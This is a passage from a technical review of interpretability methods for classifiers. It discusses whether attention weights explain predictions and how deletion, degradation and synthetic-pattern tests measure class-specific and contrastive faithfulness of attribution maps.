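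| Predicted class | Gradient, recurrent network | Word removal, recurrent network | Gradient, network without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film review | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Positive film review | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hockey | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| No diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its agreement is higher partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, which in this network makes each word's attention weight a factor in its gradient. Word removal doesn't have this problem, but it also agreed much better with attention in the simpler network. Jain and Wallace suggest that the recurrent layer mixes information from different words, so the weight at one position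 no longer corresponds to the word there.

For the second test, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing anything else in the network. The median change in the prediction was often small, even when one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". The alternative weights emphasised "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

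The diabetes task was an exception, but only for the positive class. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in the hospital records are reliable signs of diabetes. Records without diabetes contain no such words, so the weights can be distributed in almost any way with little effect on the output. Attention may therefore be informative for one class and nearly meaningless for another within the same model. The rank correlations don't reflect this difference. They are even slightly lower for the diabetes class, probably because they depend on the order of hundreds of irrelevant words.

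### Removing what received the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested classifiers with five or ten classes, where all classes shared one set of attention weights. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. This tests the inputs to the attention layer, not the original words, so it's a lower standard than Jain and Wallace's.

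The first test removed a single input. The main networks used attention over sentences, and the texts in the four datasets averaged between 4 and 16 sentences. Removing the sentence with the most attention changed the prediction in only 9% to 14% of texts. Removing a random sentence changed it less often, so the weights contain some information about importance. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class.

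Serrano and Smith then removed inputs one after another until the prediction changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each weight. For every network with a recurrent or convolutional layer before the attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

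The equations for attention pooling suggest why. The output layer in these networks is linear, so the gradient of a class's logit with respect to a(i) is e(c, i), the evidence that attention leaves out. The gradient of the top class's probability is then the weighted contrast between that class's evidence and the other classes' evidence, times a factor that is the same for every position. In the three-position example, these contrasts are 0, 3 and −4. Removing position 2, which has the highest gradient, is enough to change the prediction from P to Q, but in order of attention, position 1 has to be removed first.

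The number of words Serrano and Smith had to remove to change a prediction also depended on the type of network. They often had to remove a large share when a recurrent network applied attention to individual words. They needed to remove far fewer with a convolutional layer, which combines only nearby words, and fewer still when the network processed each word separately. In that last case, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits the idea that recurrent layers spread the same evidence over many positions, which leaves the attention weights with little influence.

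### The reply: is attention useful?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, agreed that attention correlates poorly with other measures, but rejected the argument that attention can't explain a prediction if different weights would produce the same one. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights that someone inserts afterwards don't belong to any trained model. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. A typical film review in the data has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier combines their 179 weights into a single output, so it's unsurprising that many combinations give the same result.

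"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention can serve as an explanation, using recurrent networks on binary tasks. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones. On two news datasets, the F1 score barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so the learned weights contributed little there, and finding alternative weights that give similar predictions proves little about attention as an explanation. By this standard, Read2Pheno's attention would also be a poor candidate explanation, while LAXCAT's would pass.

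The second test trains the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary from this alone. For texts in the non-diabetes class, the weights differed greatly between runs, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are less surprising.

In the third test, a simple model processes each word without its context and combines the results using fixed weights from another source. If the recurrent network's attention reflects which words matter, it should help this model. The fourth test trains a complete second network, called the adversary, to give the same predictions as the original but with attention weights as different as possible. The table shows F1 scores, including those of the simple model with the adversary's weights:

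| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
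| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with the weights it learned itself, though only slightly on the short reviews. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about which words matter, and that alternative weights are not equally good explanations.

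However, the adversary for long reviews was as accurate as the original network, with an F1 score of 0.905, even though its attention fell on words that were of little use to the simple model. Presumably its recurrent layer had carried the relevant information to those positions. Two networks can therefore make nearly the same predictions while only one attends to informative words, and a heat map alone doesn't show which kind of network produced it.

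Another possible explanation for the simple model's success is that the pattern of weights may carry some information about the recurrent network's decision, since the network processes the whole text when it computes them. Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar effect in models that select words before classifying them. Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't test for this.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that networks can make similar predictions with quite different attention, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace found by changing each text's weights separately. They advise caution for anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation", but consider attention acceptable as a plausible explanation. How easily the weights can change may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information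 Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different attention in either question answering or sentence comparison.

The dispute leaves open whether attention weights explain a classifier's choice between classes. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only binary classifiers, as did Jain and Wallace in most of their text classification experiments. Experiments with two classes can't test whether a single set of weights obscures the evidence for a third. Serrano and Smith used more classes but only checked whether the predicted class changed, not which class replaced it. None of the three papers tested label-specific attention like CAML's.

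### Adding the class back with gradients and relevance

Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of a class's logit with respect to that weight can make the explanation specific to the class. With attention pooling and a linear output layer, the product is a(i) × e(c, i), which is exactly the position's contribution to the class's logit. Using the gradient of the difference between two classes' logits instead gives the position's contribution to that difference. In Serrano and Smith's tests, removing positions in order of this product often changed the model's decision after slightly fewer removals than ranking them by the gradient alone.

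Transformers are more complicated because they apply attention in many layers, each of which mixes information between tokens. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace the output back to the input. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (August 2026) warns that this can mislead. Rollout treats the flow of information as linear and ignores the other operations between the attention layers. A token can also receive high attention without being important for the final class.

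The review contrasts this with the method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their method starts from a chosen class and passes relevance back through the network, accounting for the attention layers and the connections that bypass them. This produces a separate map for each class. In tests on images and on a text classification task, these maps outperformed maps based only on attention.

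Medical coding has moved in the same direction. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) explains its models with AttInGrad, which combines attention weights with gradient × input. The paper uses this method because Edin and colleagues found in 2024 that it did better than other gradient-based and perturbation-based methods on measures of both faithfulness and plausibility. The models no longer use label-specific attention like CAML's, because Edin and colleagues replaced it with a standard form of attention to make the models more stable.

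Some of these models also learn from passages that human annotators marked as evidence for each code, using a penalty that pushes the attention weights towards those passages. This should make the heat maps more plausible, but it can also make plausibility weaker evidence of faithfulness. A network could learn to place its attention where the annotators did while its feature vectors carry the deciding information from elsewhere in the text.

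## Testing explanations class by class

Because a plausible map can still be unfaithful, researchers usually test maps by removing the features with the highest attributions and measuring how far the class's score falls. But this test can work well for one class and hardly at all for another, and an average over all classes hides the difference.

### Removing features in order

A deletion test replaces features one after another with a baseline value, starting with the most relevant, and records the class's probability after each step. These probabilities form the deletion curve. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the usual score, the area under this curve, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in 2018. A smaller area is better. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the most relevant ones first, so a larger area is better.

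Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are quicker tests because each takes only one step. As Sarpong and Commey define them, comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only the top features remain. The two can disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose a biography contains "dental", "teeth" and "clinic", and its dentist score gets 2 points for having either or both of the first two words and 1 point for "clinic", for a total of 3. Removing "teeth" changes nothing, while removing "clinic" lowers the score by 1, so "clinic" is the better one-word explanation by comprehensiveness. But keeping only "teeth" leaves a score of 2, while keeping only "clinic" leaves 1, so "teeth" is better by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies such reversals,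 in which two accepted measures of faithfulness rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

A steep deletion curve isn't proof of a good map either. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, repeat an earlier warning that neural networks are sensitive to subtle changes, so replacing part of an input can disrupt the output even if that part contained nothing meaningful. They therefore remove features in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measure the area between the two curves. This is the degradation score:

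DS = (1/m) × Σ [p(least relevant first, i) − p(most relevant first, i)], with the sum running over the m steps

Here p is the probability of the class after i removals. For the three-word dentist example, with the words ranked by their within-class attributions, the probabilities are:

| | After 1 removal | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (clinic, teeth, licensed) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
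| Least relevant first (licensed, teeth, clinic) | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| **Difference** | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0 |

The degradation score is the average difference, 0.11. A random ranking scores about zero, and a ranking in the wrong order scores below zero.

In a three-word text, restoring the two most relevant words to a blank text gives the same result as removing the least relevant word from the full text. The insertion curve is therefore the curve for removing words from least to most relevant, read backwards. The main score for DEMUX, insertion area minus deletion area, is nearly the same as the degradation score.

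*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) lists four problems that a most-relevant-first curve can't reveal alone. The replacement values may ruin the input no matter which features they replace. A random map can produce a plausible-looking curve. A map that ranks features in the reverse of their true order looks merely weak, although reversing it would correct it. And a good average may come from only some of the sequences, such as those of one class.

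These problems may affect published rankings. *Signal or noise?* tested 12 attribution methods on 90 networks that classify heart recordings, replacing the 30% of the data that each method ranked highest. The networks' AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) was then about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and 0.92 for Grad-CAM. Šimić and colleagues used both orders on other datasets and found Grad-CAM among the most faithful methods for convolutional networks. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the data and networks differ. But if a method scatters its top-ranked points across a recording, replacing them may damage the whole signal, whatever they contained.

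Occlusion did best overall in experiments by Šimić and colleagues, which covered five kinds of network and 23 kinds of replacement. This is partly to be expected, because occlusion, like the test, works by replacing features.

### When the replacement looks like a class

The network still assigns a class to an input that has been fully replaced. In the dentist example, it gives each occupation a probability of one third on the blank text, so removing words doesn't favour any of them. Real classifiers usually give some classes a higher probability than others on blank text, so removing words tends to favour those classes.

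Suppose a network labels an engine recording "faulty" if it contains a spike and "normal" otherwise, and gives a flat line a 95% probability of being normal. Zeroing parts of a normal recording brings it closer to a flat line, so the probability of "normal" stays near 95% whichever parts are zeroed first. A perfect map and a random one would both have a degradation score of about zero. For a faulty recording, zeroing the spike sharply lowers the probability of "faulty", so a good map scores well. The test can therefore assess maps only for the faulty class.

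This problem distorts the test even if the attributions are exactly right, so it is separate from the choice of baseline when computing them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found it in images. Masking any small part of one photo made convolutional networks choose the wrong class, apparently because they reacted to the mask itself. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows a classifier's predictions shifting towards "healthy" as parts of the input are removed, even while the main evidence for the correct class remains visible.

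### A score that penalises differences between classes

Baer et al. examined this effect in time series and proposed a class-adjusted degradation score:

adjusted DS = mean DS − α × Δ

For two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between their mean scores. With more classes, it is half the average absolute difference over all pairs. The user sets α between 0 and 1, and Baer et al. use 1. In their example, the curves behave perfectly for one class, which scores 1, and don't differ for the other, which scores 0. The mean of 0.5 looks moderately good, but the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

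When the two classes are the same size and α = 1, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class means, because the average of two numbers minus half their difference is the smaller number. Readers can therefore calculate both class means from the published figures.

Baer et al. used four public datasets: two of engine recordings (FordA and FordB), one for detecting anomalies (Wafer) and one with seven classes of electrical device. They tested five attribution methods on two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. Their replacements were zeros, local averages, two kinds of random noise, two ways of inverting the signal, and nine constants from −2 to 2. The sample contained 300 recordings per class, and they replaced up to half of each recording. For occlusion maps and zeros, the results on the two-class datasets were:

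| Dataset and network | Mean score | Adjusted score (lower class mean) | Higher class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, ResNet | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer, ResNet | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.263 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

In every row, nearly all of the average comes from one class. The replacements with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes. On FordB, class 0 barely responded to any of the named replacements, while the scores for class 1 varied widely.

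The choice of replacement can even reverse a method's test result. With InceptionTime on Wafer, the same occlusion maps had a mean score of 0.278 when the test used zeros but −0.204 when it used normally distributed noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that rankings of attribution methods by deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to the replacement.

Baer et al. suspect that networks learn to associate certain replacement values with certain classes. Šimić and colleagues also found that the two FordA classes had different best replacements and quite different scores. They think the network needs fewer time steps to recognise a faulty engine than a healthy one. This could explain part of the difference, because removing time steps would then change the decision much sooner for faulty engines, even with a neutral replacement and equally good maps.

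A low class score can mean that the maps are poor, that the replacement resembles the class, or that the evidence is spread over many time steps. The adjusted score can't separate these causes. A simple check is to give the classifier an input made entirely of replacement values and see which class it predicts. Baer et al. recommend testing each recording with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes.

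The adjustment is also weaker with many classes. If six of seven equally large classes score 1 and the seventh scores 0, the mean is 0.86 and the penalty only 0.14, which leaves an adjusted score of 0.71. Publishing the score for each class would make the failure on the seventh class obvious.

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses four replacements, so that the results depend less on any single one, and measures their effect on a committee of independently trained "referee" classifiers. This shows whether classifiers in general can use the data highlighted by an explanation, but not whether the explained classifier used it.

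### Planting the answer in the data

If researchers know where the deciding pattern is, they can check a map without removing anything. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial data to test whether this check agrees with the degradation score.

Each recording had 150 time steps of random noise, with one pattern added at a random place. The pattern was a raised level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In the "amplitude" datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the "length" datasets, it lasted 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in class 0. The four patterns and two class differences gave eight datasets, each with 1,000 recordings for training and 300 for testing. Baer and colleagues trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset, and computed attribution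 maps with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

They measured location accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If the pattern covers 20% of the recording, a random map has a raw score of about 0.2, and a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. For the degradation score, they replaced time steps with either zeros or noise, as many as the pattern contained.

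Location accuracy was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The two measures were higher for opposite classes in five datasets and for the same class in three. Rank correlations between them across individual recordings ranged from −0.18 (class 0 in the dataset with sine waves of different amplitudes) to 0.291 (class 1 in the dataset with sine waves of different lengths).

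The averages of the detailed results in the paper's appendix show that the degradation score also depends heavily on the network. For the pulse, sine and trend datasets, they are:

| Dataset | Location, class 0 | Location, class 1 | ResNet DS, class 0 | ResNet DS, class 1 | InceptionTime DS, class 0 | InceptionTime DS, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
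| Amplitude, sine | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Amplitude, trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Length, pulse | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Length, sine | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Length, trend | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The degradation score favours class 0 in all six datasets with ResNet, but with InceptionTime it favours class 1 in four of them, in agreement with location accuracy. The conflict between the measures therefore comes largely from ResNet, possibly because every training recording contained a pattern. Removing the pattern produces an input unlike anything in either class, and different networks may label it differently.

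The maps for raised levels scored poorly on both measures. Baer and colleagues think this is because the methods highlighted the moments when the level changed, not the whole raised stretch.

### Is the planted pattern the right answer?

The location measure assumes that a good map covers the entire pattern, but a network may need only part of it. The network can recognise a level shift from its edges, and may need only a few peaks to identify a wave. Baer and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. Šimić and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier synthetic benchmark, because an attribution method shouldn't score lower for correctly showing that the network used only a fraction of the pattern.

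In the length datasets, both classes contain a pattern of at least 30 steps, and they differ in whether it continues. Evidence for the shorter pattern may lie just outside it, where a longer pattern would have continued, but high attributions there count as errors. This could partly explain why location accuracy is lower for class 0.

Data preparation may leave other clues to the class. From the paper's description, Baer and colleagues appear to standardise each recording separately, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A level shift of 2 over 60 of the 150 steps raises a recording's variance from 1 to 1.96, so standardising it shrinks the background noise to a standard deviation of 0.71. With a shift of 1, the noise shrinks only to 0.90. A network could then distinguish the classes by the size of the noise outside the pattern, and a faithful map would highlight that noise.

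The experiments also covered only two convolutional networks, three general-purpose attribution methods, and single-channel recordings with one compact pattern. They show that the two kinds of test can disagree, but not which one describes the network correctly. Location accuracy measures whether a map finds the pattern, while the degradation score measures how the network responds when the highlighted steps change.

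### A package for synthetic tests

Researchers have usually written their own code to generate such data. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that does this in a standard way. For each class, the user chooses a background, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle, and a pattern of a given length at a fixed or random position. The package adds the two signals together and records which time steps contain the pattern. The generated series can have several channels, with the patterns at the same time in each or at different times.

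The package then compares attributions with the recorded positions using eight measures. The simplest one checks whether the highest attribution falls inside the pattern. Another computes the share of the total attribution that falls inside it. For a pattern with k steps, a third counts how many of the k top-ranked steps are inside the pattern. Baer compares the package with seven others and finds that none of them offers both synthetic time series and location measures. Users need other software to compute attributions or run deletion tests.

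Baer explains that the main weakness of the approach is its assumption that the planted pattern is the only difference between the classes. If that holds, an accurate network has probably learned to use the pattern. The reasoning fails if the generator accidentally creates another difference, such as a systematic gap in signal statistics. Users can check for one by replacing the planted stretch in every recording with plain noise of the same length and training a new classifier. If the new classifier still distinguishes the classes, the recorded positions don't cover everything that separates them.

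*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using interventions on the model to define a feature's true importance, instead of assuming that the network uses the features the researcher planted. Its tests cover time series, simple images and tables.

### Why one class's score can't test a contrast

A map for "why dentist rather than surgeon?" should rank "teeth" first and give "clinic" and "licensed" zero. A test that measures only the dentist score would penalise this map, because "clinic" contributes most to that score. The table below shows degradation scores for three removal orders. These scores can exceed 1 because they are calculated from logits or differences between logits, not probabilities.

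| Order of words, most relevant first | Dentist logit | Dentist minus surgeon | Dentist minus accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinic, teeth, licensed | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| teeth, clinic, licensed | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| teeth, licensed, clinic | −0.67 | 1.00 | −1.33 |

The first order is correct for the dentist logit and for the contrast with accountant, but it scores zero on the contrast with surgeon. The other two orders are equally correct for the surgeon contrast, since they differ only in the order of "clinic" and "licensed", which are tied at zero there. Measured by the dentist logit, however, one scores 0.33 and the other −0.67.

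Testing a contrast requires measuring the gap between the fact and the foil. The probability of "dentist" is not enough, because it compares that class with every alternative instead of the one the reader asked about. Removing features in both orders is still useful, because whatever replaces them may favour one of the two classes and move the gap by itself.

### Questions with a reference frame and a level of detail

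Elisha and colleagues argue that most tests of saliency maps were designed for only one kind of question. They classify questions along two axes. The reference frame is "pointwise" for questions without a foil and "contrastive" for questions with one. Granularity is the level of detail, from a single class to a group of related classes. The main combinations are:

| | Single class | Group of classes |
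|---|---|---|
| **Pointwise** | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| **Contrastive** | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

Questions can also mix the levels, such as "Why husky and not other dogs?" Elisha and colleagues provide new measures for every kind of question except the plain "Why husky?", which existing tests already cover. For a contrast between two classes, the measure is

CCS = area under the curve of p(A) − p(B), as the highlighted regions disappear

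where CCS stands for Contrastive Contrastivity Score, A is the network's top class and B is its next choice within the same group. The map being tested explains why B rather than A, so removing its highlighted regions should weaken B and widen the gap. The test blacks out between 10% and 90% of the image in steps of 10%.

The other three measures work similarly. The score for one class against the rest of its group combines the fall in that class's probability with the average rise in the others. The score for a whole group is the average fall in probability within the group, and the score for two groups combines the fall in one with the rise in the other.

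Elisha and colleagues tested these measures only on images, with ten combinations of network type and explanation method. For ResNet-50, another convolutional network, on the VOC photo collection, the results were as follows. Higher is better except in the last column:

| Method | Class vs class | Class vs group | Group | Group vs group | Ordinary deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions | 25.45 | 5.23 | 46.48 | 36.35 | 11.35 |
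| Grad-CAM | 22.79 | 4.65 | 42.14 | 32.97 | 14.62 |
| Score-CAM | 22.16 | 4.39 | 40.12 | 32.03 | 14.45 |
| SHAP | 16.38 | 3.41 | 32.27 | 27.00 | 20.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.76 | 2.79 | 27.59 | 23.22 | 18.33 |

The winning method combines gradients from several layers of the network, and three of the paper's four authors helped develop it. All four new measures rank the five methods in the same order, and ordinary deletion gives nearly the same ranking. The new measures may test something more useful than deletion does, but in this experiment they hardly change which method looks best.

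The results also can't show whether contrastive maps answer contrastive questions better than ordinary maps do, because Elisha and colleagues adapted each method to the question before testing it. Testing this would require scoring both kinds of map with the same contrastive measure, as Eriksson and colleagues did in their bird experiments.

Another weakness of CCS is that it doesn't subtract the gap between A and B that exists before anything is removed. If A starts far ahead of B, the score can be high whatever the map highlights. This doesn't matter when comparing methods on the same images and network, since they all start with the same gap. But it makes CCS unreliable for comparing networks, and CCS scores can't be reliably compared with the other measures, which do subtract their starting values.

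Elisha and colleagues conclude from the higher group scores that faithful explanations are easier to produce for groups than for single classes. The printed formula makes this doubtful. Each group has at least five classes, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't fall by more than 0.2. If the published scores are percentages, the score of 46.48 is more than twice the maximum of 20. The code presumably uses a different formula or scale.

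The approach is not specific to images. For a sequence classifier, one would replace tokens or time steps instead of pixels, and could compute the degradation score on the gap between two logits. Both curves start from the same gap, so the starting value cancels.

### Which test fits which question

| Question | What to do | What a good explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Why P? | Remove features in both orders and record P's logit | The logit falls sooner with the most relevant first |
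| Why P rather than Q? | Remove features in both orders and record the gap between the logits of P and Q | The gap shrinks sooner with the most relevant first |
| What counts against P? | Remove the features with the most negative attributions | P's logit rises |
| Why this group of classes? | Remove the features highlighted for the group | The group's total probability falls |
| Where is the deciding pattern? | Compare the map with a planted pattern | The highest attributions fall inside it |
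| What does the model use for P in general? | Remove the summarised patterns from new sequences of class P | The model recognises P less often than after random removals |

The test should measure the same output that the map explains. If the map explains a probability, the test should measure that probability, because a logit can rise while the probability falls. Pandey and colleagues used the third test for TimeSliver's negative attributions. This test is easy to leave out, because a deletion test that stops halfway may never reach the features that count against the class.

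None of these tests measures whether maps differ between classes. *CASE* (2025), which presents a contrastive method for images, evaluates this separately from the fall in the predicted class's confidence. Separate tests make sense because maps can differ without being faithful, as DEMUX's overlap measure showed.

Like the others, the last test in the table needs separate results for each class. Suppose a two-class model is always right, and removing the summarised patterns lowers its accuracy to 50%. The removal may have made both classes unrecognisable. But accuracy would also be 50% if the model assigned every altered sequence to class 0, getting all of class 0 right and all of class 1 wrong. In that case, the test would provide no evidence about the summary for class 0.
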